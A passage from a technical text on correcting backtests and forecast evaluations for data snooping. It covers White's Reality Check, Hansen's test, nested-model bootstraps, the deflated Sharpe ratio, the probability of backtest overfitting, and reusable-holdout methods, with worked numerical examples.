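White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, estimates these correlations by resampling the test period. For a search over return forecasts, the steps are:

1. For each model k and test month t, compute the gain gₖₜ = (rₜ − mₜ)² − (rₜ − fₖₜ)², which is the benchmark's squared error minus the model's.
2. Average each model's gains over the n test months to get ḡₖ, and record V, the largest value of √n·ḡₖ.
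3. Build an artificial test period of n months by drawing blocks of consecutive months from the real one. Use the same months for every model.
4. Compute each model's average gain in the artificial period, ḡₖ*, and subtract its real average. Record V*, the largest value of √n·(ḡₖ* − ḡₖ).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times. The corrected p-value is the share of V* values that are at least as large as V.

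Using the same months for every model preserves the correlations between models, so nearly identical models add little to the maximum. Drawing the months in blocks preserves any correlation from one month to the next. White starts at a random month, then either continues to the following month or, with probability q, jumps to a new random one, so the blocks average 1/q months.

The subtraction in step 4 is called recentring. A model that did well in the real test period will also tend to do well in periods drawn from it. Subtracting the model's real average gives a distribution for a model exactly as good as the benchmark, so V* measures how far the best of many such models beats the benchmark by luck.

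White tried the method on daily returns of the S&P 500. He took 29 indicators that traders calculate from past prices, such as momentum and moving averages, and fitted all 3,654 regressions that use exactly three of them. The benchmark was a constant forecast, and the test period was 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994.

| Measure | Benchmark | Best of 3,654 | p-value if it were the only model | Corrected p-value |
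|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.641% | 0.637% | 0.107 | 0.367 |
| Days with the right direction | 50.8% | 54.7% | 0.0036 | 0.204 |

In the second row, a model that predicts the market's direction on 54.7% of days looks highly significant by its uncorrected p-value, but the best of 3,654 worthless models would do as well about one time in five. A Bonferroni correction would have given a p-value of 1.

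The researcher can add models as she goes, because she has to keep only V, the 1,000 values of V* and the list of resampled months. In White's example, the p-value rose gradually as he added unsuccessful models and dropped each time he found a new best one. But the test corrects only for the models she enters, so the p-value will be too low if she leaves out the failures.

### Hansen's test for superior predictive ability

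Including poor models makes the Reality Check less likely to detect a good one. Suppose models A and B have average gains of 3 and −4, and in one artificial period they average 4 and 0. Recentring subtracts each model's original average, which leaves 1 for A and 4 for B. V* therefore comes from B, which had no realistic chance of being selected in the real search.

Including many models that do worse than the benchmark can make a real result look insignificant. Suppose one model has a t-statistic of 2, which alone gives a one-sided p-value of 2.3%, and 99 other independent models have t-statistics of around −5. The Reality Check treats all 100 as if they were as good as the benchmark. If their gains are equally variable, the best would then have a 90% chance of reaching a t-statistic of at least 2, so the corrected p-value is 90%.

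Hansen's 2005 superior predictive ability test makes two changes. It divides each model's average gain by its standard error, so a model with erratic gains doesn't dominate the maximum. It also does not recentre models that did clearly worse than the benchmark, meaning those with a t-statistic below −√(2 ln ln n), which is −1.84 for 240 months. Those models keep their poor averages in the artificial periods and almost never produce the maximum. In the example with 99 bad models, the p-value would fall to roughly 2.3%.

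Under the Reality Check, adding bad models to the comparison can make a good model look insignificant. This is a problem for automated searches, which can easily generate thousands of bad candidates. Hansen's test is largely unaffected by bad models, although mediocre ones still make significance harder to reach.

### When every model contains the benchmark

Return forecasts cause a further problem for both tests. The benchmark, the historical mean, is what a regression forecasts when all its slopes are zero, so it is a special case of, or "nested" in, every larger model. Each useless slope lowers a larger model's expected R², by about 0.2 points in the running example, so a test that assumes an average gain of zero will rarely find a significant gain.

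The mathematics behind the Reality Check also requires at least one model that doesn't contain the benchmark, as Clark and McCracken (2010) explain in *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models*. If every model contains the benchmark and the features are useless, all the models make the same forecast when their slopes are set to the true values. The gains then have no variance, and the usual normal approximation fails. White's example has this flaw because his benchmark, a constant forecast, is nested in all 3,654 regressions. His corrected p-value of 0.367 for squared errors may therefore be too high.

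Clark and West deal with the first problem by adding back Σdₜ², the penalty for departing from the mean in the earlier formula for the reduction in squared error. With dₜ = fₜ − mₜ, this leaves the monthly values

cₜ = 2dₜ(rₜ − mₜ)

The test statistic is the average of cₜ divided by its standard error. Only a positive result counts as evidence for the model, so a value above 1.282 is significant at the 10% level and a value above 1.645 at the 5% level. Both cutoffs are slightly strict. In 48 sets of simulations at the 10% level, the adjusted test typically gave a false positive 8% of the time, compared with about 1% for the unadjusted test.

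Clark and West tested the dividend-price ratio as a predictor of the S&P 500's monthly excess return over 1964–2004. With an expanding training window, the model had a mean squared error of 19.14, against 18.91 for the historical mean, which is an R² of −1.2%. Adjusting for estimation noise lowers the model's error by almost 0.7, to below that of the historical mean, but the t-statistic is only 1.17, and 0.04 with a ten-year rolling window.

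A model can pass this test and still forecast worse than the benchmark. When Clark and West forecast GDP growth with a rolling window, the larger model had a higher mean squared error than the benchmark (3.93 against 3.89), but its adjusted t-statistic was 2.07. The four-month example from the first section shows why. The bold model's values of cₜ are ten times as large as the cautious model's every month, and so is their standard error. Both models therefore have an adjusted t-statistic of 0.12, even though R² is 0.54% for the cautious model and −15.4% for the bold one.

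The Clark–West test is suitable for checking whether a feature contains any information about returns, but an investor still needs the unadjusted R².

Even the adjusted test often misses weak features. Clark and West simulated a weak feature that did predict returns, and with 720 test months the most sensitive version of their test detected it at most 39% of the time. They say the feature had an R² of about 5%, but the parameters they list imply about 0.2%, which fits the low detection rate much better.

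The adjustment doesn't correct for a search, so a cutoff of 1.645 is too low for the best of many subsets.

### A bootstrap for many nested models

Clark and McCracken correct for both the search and the nesting by generating returns that the features can't predict and then repeating all the forecasts. For one-month forecasts, the procedure is:

1. Regress returns on all the candidate features over the full sample and save the residuals.
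2. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution.
3. Add the results to the benchmark's fitted values, here the mean return, to create an artificial return series. Leave the features unchanged.
4. Refit every model on the artificial returns, forecast the test period, and record the highest test statistic.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 many times and compare the real winner's statistic with the recorded ones.

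This method multiplies the residuals by random numbers, which removes any link with the features but keeps volatile months volatile. White's method resamples the errors of existing forecasts, whereas this one re-estimates the slopes on useless features in every repetition. The estimation error in those slopes therefore lowers the artificial scores as much as the real ones. This takes far more computing, but 1,000 repetitions of 1,023 small regressions are still manageable.

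In Clark and McCracken's simulations, White's method, applied to a t-statistic for the gain, gave false positives at most 1.2% of the time when the intended rate was 10%. For one-quarter forecasts, their own bootstrap method averaged 10.8% in two of three designs and 15% in the third, which was modelled on 16 standard predictors of stock returns. The 15% rate fell to about 10% when they removed the correlation between surprises in the features and surprises in returns. Real valuation ratios have this correlation because a fall in prices immediately raises the dividend yield. A researcher who uses such features should treat a borderline result from this bootstrap with some suspicion.

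The new method detects real predictability much more often. In one simulation, Clark and McCracken compared 127 models over 80 training quarters and 80 test quarters, with one feature that had real predictive power. Using the t-statistic, their bootstrap detected it 43% of the time, compared with 6% for White's method and 13% for Hansen's test. With a second statistic, which divides the gain by the model's mean squared error, the rates were 67% for their bootstrap and 21% for White's method. But the feature explained about 7% of the variance that the benchmark left over, far more than any plausible market predictor would, so all of these rates would be lower for stock returns.

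*Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets* offers a quicker alternative that doesn't require refitting any models. It compares the highest Clark–West t-statistic with the maximum of correlated normal variables. Clark and McCracken found that this worked reasonably well for forecasts one quarter ahead, but gave false positives up to 36% of the time for forecasts four quarters ahead.

### Corrected tests of market predictors

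Rapach and Wohar (2006), in *In-sample vs. out-of-sample tests of stock return predictability*, applied tests of this kind to annual US stock returns covering most of the twentieth century. Several financial variables predicted returns both in-sample and out of sample, and some of this evidence survived a bootstrap that allows for the search across variables. They also found that in-sample and out-of-sample tests mostly agreed when the out-of-sample tests were good at detecting real effects.

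This is better evidence than an uncorrected test would give, but their bootstrap could account only for the variables they included, not for the earlier searches that had picked those variables.

Engelberg, McLean and colleagues (2021) took features that predict which stocks will do better than others, averaged each one across firms, and used the averages to forecast the return of the whole market. After allowing for the number of features and the correlations between them, they found only weak evidence of predictability, especially out of sample.

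### Higher hurdles for stock-level signals

Researchers have tested so many features for predicting differences between stocks that some want a stricter standard for everyone. Harvey, Liu and Zhu proposed in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016) that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0 instead of the usual 2.0. They argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false.

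Researchers had by then tested at least 316 factors. A Bonferroni correction for 316 tests would require a t-statistic of 3.78, so a hurdle of 3.0 is fairly lenient by that standard. The true number of tests is also higher, because researchers rarely publish failures.

Chordia, Goyal and Saretto avoided the problem of unpublished tests by generating the strategies themselves. In *p-Hacking* (2017), they built more than two million and concluded that most of those that look significant in a single test are false discoveries. According to LeCompte's *Brute Force Stock Trading Signal Discovery*, they started from 156 variables and used data from 1972 to 2015. Only 17 of the 2.1 million strategies passed all their tests, and those 17 had no theory behind them. To pass, a strategy needed a t-statistic above 3.79 for its return after adjusting for six common risk factors, a t-statistic above 3.12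 in a regression across stocks, and a Sharpe ratio above 0.12.

The figure of 17 exaggerates how rare real signals are, because a signal had to pass three tests at once, and a useful one could easily fail any of them. The published version, *Anomalies and False Rejections* (2020), is less pessimistic. It puts the hurdle at 3.8 for risk-adjusted returns and 3.4 for regressions across stocks, and estimates that about 45% of discoveries would be false if researchers ignored multiple testing.

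A Bonferroni correction for 2.1 million tests would require a t-statistic of about 5.6. Chordia and colleagues can use lower hurdles because they limit the proportion of false discoveries instead of trying to prevent every one. In an intermediate version of their paper, *Anomalies and Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2018), they compared several correction methods and recommended only those that adapt to the data.

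### What a higher hurdle discards

Raising the t-statistic threshold also rejects more real predictors. If a real signal has an expected t-statistic of 2.5, its measured t-statistic will exceed 1.96 in about 71% of samples, 3.0 in 31% and 3.8 in 10%. The problem is worse for market forecasts. A feature with a true R² of 0.5% needs about 800 months of data for an expected t-statistic of 2, and about 1,800 months, or 150 years, for one of 3.

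A t-statistic of 2.5 is therefore weak evidence after a large search, but it doesn't show that the feature is useless. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) proposes setting the hurdle by weighing false discoveries against missed ones. An investor who would lose more by hiring an unskilled fund manager than by overlooking a skilled one can then choose a stricter cutoff. The paper also finds that existing methods often fail to detect managers who really outperform.

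Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, dispute the need for a higher hurdle among published predictors. They studied 156 predictors and estimated that publication bias accounts for only 12% of the average return. The returns differ too much from one predictor to another for luck to explain most of them. Using statistics that Harvey and colleagues recommend, they calculated that a t-statistic of 1.8 is enough for a predictor that can survive journal review.

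The two hurdles differ partly because they apply to different sets of candidates. If half of the candidates are real predictors, most of those with a t-statistic above 2 will be real, but if only one in a thousand is real, nearly all of those above 2 will be false. Journal review may raise the share of real predictors, whereas a program that combines accounting variables has no such filter. A hurdle of 1.8 for published signals is therefore no guide to the right hurdle for an automated search.

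*Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to Be Raised?* questions whether anyone can estimate the right hurdle from published results. The estimate depends on how many tests failed and on their t-statistics, which journals rarely publish. Different guesses about the missing results can fit the published ones about equally well and still imply very different hurdles. The share of published findings that are false is easier to estimate because it depends mainly on results that researchers can see. The researcher in the running example avoids this problem if she keeps the scores of all 1,023 subsets.

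## The deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting

Practitioners often judge the winner of a search by its Sharpe ratio instead of its R². The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) measures whether that ratio is higher than luck would produce in a search of the same size. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) estimates how often the search picks a model that does worse than the median candidate on other data. The researcher in the running example can compute the PBO from her R² scores, but to use the DSR she would first have to turn her 1,023 forecasts into trading strategies.

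### The luck bar and the deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for both selection and returns that don't follow a normal distribution. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which studies strategy searches run by language models, sets out the calculation in two steps. The first gives a bar, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N useless strategies would reach on average:

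SR₀ = √V · K(N)

Here V is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, and K(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, as before. The second step compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, with the bar:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃·SR + (γ₄ − 1)·SR²/4) )

T is the number of returns. The skewness, γ₃, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis, γ₄, measures how often extreme returns occur and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If the returns are monthly, both Sharpe ratios must be monthly too. The expression in the outer brackets is the winner's distance above the bar in standard errors, and Φ converts that distance into a probability.

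Suppose a researcher runs 100 independent trials on ten years of normally distributed monthly returns, and the trials' annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. K(100) is 2.53, so the bar is 0.5 × 2.53, or about 1.27. Her best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. The monthly equivalents are 0.433 for the strategy and 0.365 for the bar. The difference is 0.71 standard errors, which gives a DSR of about 0.76. With a bar of zero, the difference would be 4.5 standard errors and the probability would be over 0.9999.

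With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the deflated Sharpe ratio falls to 0.72, because occasional large losses make a measured Sharpe ratio less reliable.

### How to read the probability

The DSR is one minus the p-value from a test of whether the true Sharpe ratio equals the threshold. It is usually described as the probability that the true ratio exceeds the threshold, but it isn't the probability that the strategy has skill, which also depends on how many of the candidates have any.

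The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) compares the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio with the average that the best of many useless strategies would reach, so a useless winner typically has a DSR of around 0.5. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 versions of a strategy that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a DSR of 0.423, about what a search through useless strategies would produce.

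Users often require a DSR of at least 0.95, which is much stricter than a 5% significance test. The winner must beat the bar by 1.645 standard errors, but the best of 100 useless results varies by only about 0.43 standard errors between searches. If all 100 strategies were useless and V measured luck correctly, the winner would reach 0.95 in about 0.2% of searches.

A threshold this strict also rejects good strategies. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2025) lists ignoring a test's power as one of five common errors. In the example, even with a lower benchmark Sharpe ratio of 0.80, a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would reach a DSR of 0.95 in only about 14% of ten-year histories.

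### Which spread to use

That lower bar of 0.80 comes from a different choice of V. Over ten years, the annual Sharpe ratios of useless strategies have a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32, from luck alone. The trials in the example had a standard deviation of 0.5, so some of them must really be better than others. If the researcher uses 0.32 instead of 0.5, the winner's DSR rises from 0.76 to 0.98, and the winner passes.

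The observed spread is a poor measure of luck when a search includes terrible strategies, because they raise the bar for the good ones. *What survives honest evaluation?* leaves out some deliberately faulty strategies for this reason. Santoni and colleagues tested the theoretical spread in simulated markets and now use it instead. They also found that 60% to 95% of the DSR values in their records were exactly zero after rounding, depending on the type of strategy. They therefore rank strategies by the number of standard errors from the bar, which still distinguishes bad results from much worse ones.

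The choice of V also determines how to handle correlated trials. If every pair of trials has correlation ρ, the observed spread already includes the √(1 − ρ) reduction derived earlier, so the researcher should use the full N. If she also replaces N with an effective number of trials, she corrects for the correlation twice. With 500 trials and a correlation of 0.6, the earlier formula gives an effective number of 2.8, and using it would lower the bar from 1.9 standard errors to 0.5. An effective number makes more sense with the theoretical spread, which doesn't account for correlation.

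Sometimes a researcher can't recover the observed spread across all trials. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) estimates it from seven rules for selling stocks, the only trials its researchers could rerun. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, because other trials also varied the rules for buying. If the results of those other trials varied more than the results of the seven, the bar is too low.

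Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested whether language models' readings of company news predict stock returns. Most of their 545 logged trials had scores other than Sharpe ratios, so they used the theoretical spread. Their bar was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of their preregistered strategies passed. A bar this high is consistent with the length of their blinded test period, roughly 140 days. It is probably too strict, because they had made their choices on earlier data, so luck in the 545 trials couldn't raise scores on the unseen test period.

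### Harvey and Liu's haircut

Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, reduce the Sharpe ratio itself. For independent tests, the method is:

1. Multiply the annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years to get a t-statistic, and find its two-sided p-value, p.
2. Compute 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that at least one of N useless strategies would do as well.
3. Find the Sharpe ratio that would have this larger p-value in a single test.

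The haircut is the percentage reduction in the Sharpe ratio. In one of their examples, a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, which gives a p-value of 0.0008. Corrected for 200 tests, the p-value rises to 0.15. If only one strategy had been tested, a p-value of 0.15 would correspond to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, so the haircut is nearly 60%.

Investors often halve every backtested Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu argue that this is too harsh on the best strategies and too lenient on weak ones. They illustrate the point with three well-known strategies for US stocks: buying stocks with high earnings relative to their price, buying recent winners (momentum), and favouring low-risk stocks over high-risk ones (betting against beta).

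| Strategy | Annual Sharpe ratio | t-statistic | Haircut, 10 tests | Haircut, 50 tests | Haircut, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-price ratio | 0.43 | 2.99 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Momentum | 0.67 | 4.70 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Betting against beta | 0.78 | 7.29 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

The length of the record matters as much as the Sharpe ratio. Betting against beta has almost the same ratio as the strategy in the 20-year example, but its t-statistic implies about 87 years of data. Adjusting for 100 tests would cut the 20-year strategy's Sharpe ratio by 47% and that of betting against beta by 9%.

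For correlated tests, Harvey and Liu use the Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli corrections from the previous section, and prefer Benjamini–Yekutieli. They acknowledge that the number of tests is a matter of judgment.

The reduced Sharpe ratio shouldn't be read as a forecast of future performance, because it stays positive even when the winning strategy is worthless, with a median of 0.15 over 20 years. The haircut and the DSR can also lead to different conclusions. After 100 independent tests, the ten-year strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 has a reduced Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 and a corrected p-value below 0.1%, although its DSR was only 0.76. The haircut formula doesn't use the observed spread of Sharpe ratios across the tests, or test whether the winner beats the best useless strategy by a further margin.

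### Estimating the winner's true Sharpe ratio

An investor may care less about significance than about what the winner will earn. Subtracting the luck bar from its Sharpe ratio seems an obvious estimate, but *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* advises against this after comparing several methods in simulations. It recommends James–Stein shrinkage, which moves the winner's ratio towards the average of all the trials, S̄:

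estimate = S̄ + s·(SR − S̄), where s = 1 − (N − 2) / (y·Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

Sᵢ is the annual Sharpe ratio of trial i, and y is the number of years. If s comes out negative, the researcher sets it to zero. The fraction compares the spread expected from luck with the spread observed. In the ten-year example, if the trials' Sharpe ratios average zero, s is 0.60 and the estimate is 0.91. If their standard deviation were only 0.32, luck could explain all of the spread, and the estimate would be close to zero.

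A wider spread of Sharpe ratios across trials lowers the DSR because it raises the threshold that the best Sharpe ratio must beat, but it raises the James–Stein estimate because it suggests that some strategies really are better than others. The James–Stein interpretation is more reasonable when the trials are different ideas with similar amounts of noise.

The simulations also tested how well each estimate ranks the winners of different searches. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the winners in order of their true Sharpe ratios.

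| Estimate | Independent trials | Correlated trials | Correlation between 0.75 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James–Stein | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Winner's ratio minus luck bar | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Winner's ratio, uncorrected | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

The uncorrected ratio does slightly better than the others when the trials are nearly identical, because luck then affects every trial in the same way and has little influence on which one scores highest.

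### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the selection process by repeating it on many halves of the same history. They call the procedure combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

1. Make a table with one row for each period and one column for each trial, containing the trial's returns or forecast gains.
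2. Divide the rows into an even number of equal blocks, keeping them in time order.
3. Choose half of the blocks, score every trial on them, and note the winner.
4. Score every trial on the other half and find the winner's rank there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every way of choosing half of the blocks.
6. The PBO is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks below the median on the other half.

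"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" recommends 16 blocks for most uses, which gives 12,870 splits. The method works with any score that a researcher can compute on part of the data, including R². It tests only the choice among models and doesn't refit them, unlike the combinatorial purged cross-validation described earlier.

This invented example has four feature subsets and four blocks of test months. The table shows how much lower each subset's squared error is than the historical mean's, in arbitrary units.

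| Subset | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | −4 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 4 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 1 |

Every subset's R² has the same divisor, so the subset with the largest reduction also has the highest R². There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four:

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Winner's gain there | Its gain on the other blocks | Its rank there |
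|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 7 | −6 | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | C | 5 | 2 | 2nd |
| 1 and 4 | A | 4 | −3 | 4th |
| 2 and 3 | B | 6 | −5 | 4th |
| 2 and 4 | D | 4 | −3 | 4th |
| 3 and 4 | C | 4 | 3 | 2nd |

The winner falls below the median in four of the six splits, so the PBO is 67%. Yet C, the best subset over the whole history, beat the historical mean in every block. The high PBO means that choosing a subset using half of these data is unreliable, but C may still be useful.

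### Applying it to the 1,023 subsets

In the running example, the researcher records each subset's gain over the historical mean in every test month, in a table with a row for each of the 240 months and a column for each of the 1,023 subsets. She divides the rows into 16 blocks of 15 months, splits the blocks into two halves, and ranks the subsets by R² on each half.

If all ten features are useless, the PBO averages about 40%, so the winner on one half beats the median subset on the other half slightly more often than not. This is because the winner has about four features on average, and smaller subsets of useless features tend to perform less badly on new data than larger ones. The winner's average R² on the other half is still −0.7%.

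If one of the features has a true R² of 0.5%, the PBO is again about 40%. With a signal this weak, 120 months of data aren't enough to identify the subsets that contain it, so she can't tell from the PBO whether any of her features work.

### What a high or low value shows

Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the PBO is above 5%. Santoni and colleagues accept any PBO up to 50%, and the useless search above would usually fall within that limit.

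The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) works much better with strong signals. Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on fixed days of the month. On 1,000 days of random prices, the best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and the PBO was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best Sharpe ratio rose only a little, to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

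Another of their simulations overstates how well the PBO detects useless strategies. They adjusted 100 random return series so that each had a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full history. A series that did well in one half then had to do badly in the other, so the PBO was close to 100%. Without this adjustment, if the strategies were independent and useless, the strategy that did best in one half would be equally likely to have any rank in the other, and the PBO would average 50%.

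The PBO can also be high when every candidate is good. If 100 strategies have nearly the same high Sharpe ratio, luck decides which one ranks first in one half of the data, and that strategy will often fall below the median in the other half. Harvey and Liu's method could find all 100 significant. A low PBO doesn't mean the winner makes money, because the winner may only lose less than the others. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of trading systems built on language models, also warns against reading the PBO as the probability of a loss.

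Bailey and colleagues calculate a standard error of less than half a percentage point for the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) with 16 blocks, but they treat the 12,870 splits as independent. All the splits reuse the same 16 blocks, so the PBO is less precise than this figure suggests, and a different stretch of history could give a very different value.

### Keeping a complete record of trials

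The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) requires the number of trials and usually the spread of their scores, while the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) requires every trial's result in every period. If a researcher leaves out failed trials, she lowers the Sharpe ratio that the DSR attributes to luck. She also distorts the PBO, because its median then covers only the trials she kept.

Adding bad trials makes the winning strategy look less reliable by the DSR but more reliable by the PBO. The DSR falls because there are more trials, often with a wider spread. The PBO falls because the bad trials lower the median to which the winner is compared. For an automated search that improves its candidates step by step, Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend including only the final result of each search in the PBO table. *What survives honest evaluation?* instead includes every recorded trial,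 which may make its PBO too low if the early candidates were poor.

The number of trials depends on how the researcher selects a result. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. A researcher who picks the combination with the best average has chosen among 12 candidates, but one who picks the best single run has chosen among up to 60. When the history of trials is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026) reports only ordinary performance figures and intervals for the strategies it studied, which is better than calculating a DSR from a guessed number of trials.

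A researcher also shouldn't search for the strategy with the lowest PBO. Selecting on PBO would make its value for her final choice too optimistic, as happens with test R² when it is used to choose features.

### Errors that neither measure corrects

The standard DSR formula allows for skewness and kurtosis but assumes that returns are independent over time. Real markets have calm and turbulent periods, which change the standard error of a Sharpe ratio. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive a formula that accounts for this effect.

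Neither measure corrects for mistakes in the backtest itself, such as using a feature that contained future information or underestimating trading costs, because both are calculated from the recorded returns. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs. The programs produced identical results when trading was free, but at the highest trading costs, the total returns of strategies that traded heavily differed by up to 3.71 percentage points. During quality checks, the researchers also found that one widely used program divides the user's commission rate by 100 by default.

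Santoni and colleagues tested whether such measures predict later performance. They combined the DSR, the PBO and three other checks into a single score. In simulated markets, the score ranked a strategy with real skill above one without it 98.9% of the time, but the DSR alone did almost as well, at 98.8%. They then fixed their analysis before applying it once to unseen market data. The score's rank correlation with later performance was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. Few of the strategies in that test seemed to have any real advantage, so there was little skill for the score to detect.

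## Repeated use of one test set by people and automated searches

The deflated Sharpe ratio uses the number of trials, as if the researcher had listed every candidate before seeing any scores. But in many searches, a researcher, or a program that improves its candidates step by step, uses earlier test scores to choose what to try next. In these adaptive searches, a simple count of candidates can badly understate how much luck contributed to the final candidate's score.

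### How a few scores can replace a large search

If the ten features in the running example are uncorrelated, the researcher can find the best of the 1,023 subsets in only 11 trials. She scores each feature alone, then combines the ones with a positive R² and scores the combination. This gives her the same subset as scoring all 1,023, with the same average R² of 1.1% if every feature is useless.

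She fits only one combination, but different test returns would have led her to a different one. Her ten yes-or-no decisions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, so her short search can end at as many combinations as the exhaustive one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out more generally in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that adaptive choices can exponentially increase the number of different analyses a researcher might have run, depending on the sample.

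Test scores become more inflated as a researcher tries more features. If she scores 100 useless features one at a time, the best one's test R² averages about 1.4%, which is roughly what a correction for 100 trials would allow for. If she then combines the 39 or so features with positive scores, the combination's R² averages about 10% on the test set but about −6% on new data. The combination adds only one trial, so the usual correction for 101 trials is far too small.

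If every step of a search follows a written rule, a researcher can rerun the search on artificial returns to measure how much luck raised the score, or use nested validation to keep that luck out of the score. She can't do this for choices she made by judgment, because she doesn't know what she would have tried after seeing other scores.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout* (2015), ran a similar search on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training observations and 10,000 test observations (the "holdout"). Each observation had 10,000 random features and a random label of +1 or −1. They kept a feature only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. From these, they took the 500 with the largest training correlations and predicted each label by a vote among them.

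The resulting classifier averaged more than 63% accuracy on the test set over 100 runs, although its true accuracy was 50%. A useless feature passes the check about 5% of the time, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. Each of these predicts the test labels correctly about 50.6% of the time, and combining their 500 votes raises accuracy on the test set to 63%.

Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which holds the test data and answers the researcher's questions about them. A question can be about any average of values between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy. For each question, the program takes these steps:

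1. Compute the average on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, return the training value.
3. If they differ by more, return the test value plus fresh noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

In the noise experiment, chance differences between a feature's training and test correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.014, and the threshold was 0.04. The program therefore nearly always returns the training correlation, which the researcher already knew, so she learns almost nothing about the test labels. If her finished classifier overfits the training set, its training and test accuracies differ by more than the threshold, and the program returns a figure close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the features carried real information, and this method still produced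 a good classifier.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. It ensures that changing a single observation barely changes the probability of any answer. The answers therefore reveal little about the sample's peculiarities, which a search would otherwise exploit.

The amount of data needed for accurate answers grows in proportion to the number of adaptive questions when the answers are ordinary test scores, but only with the logarithm of the number of questions when they are fixed in advance. Thresholdout comes much closer to logarithmic growth. Hardt (2015), one of its inventors, writes in a blog post that the number of permitted uses grows roughly with the square of the size of the test set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this as a limit on the number of bad hypotheses. Questions that pass the check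 use up almost none of this limit.

### The Ladder

Online competitions have the same problem, because entrants submit many models and see a score each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a scoreboard that reveals less. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best score. A second version automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two models' scores.

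They tested this version against an attack on a scoreboard with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. After 1,000 submissions to an ordinary scoreboard, the combined list would score about 61% on average, although it is pure guesswork. On the Ladder, the attacker learns only from submissions that clearly beat the previous best. These quickly become rare, and the attack produced only a small bias.

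With k submissions and n labels, the error of an ordinary scoreboard can grow as √(k/n), whereas the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). When Blum and Hardt rescored a real contest of 1,785 submissions with the Ladder, the rankings barely changed. The Ladder therefore did no harm, but the contest had little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that reusing a test set is sometimes harmless because analysts informally follow a similar rule, checking only whether a new model clearly beats the last one.

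### Why return histories are too short

Thresholdout's noise experiment had 10,000 test observations. Collecting that many monthly returns would take 833 years.

The amount of data matters because the threshold has to be larger than ordinary chance differences. With 480 training months and 240 test months, the difference between a useless feature's training and test correlations has a standard deviation of about 0.08. A threshold as strict as the one in the noise experiment would be about 0.22, while a good market forecast has a correlation of only 0.07, so the program would confirm nearly every feature, useful or not. Daily data provide 10,000 observations in 40 years, but a forecast of the same quality has a daily correlation of only about 0.015, still below the original threshold of 0.04.

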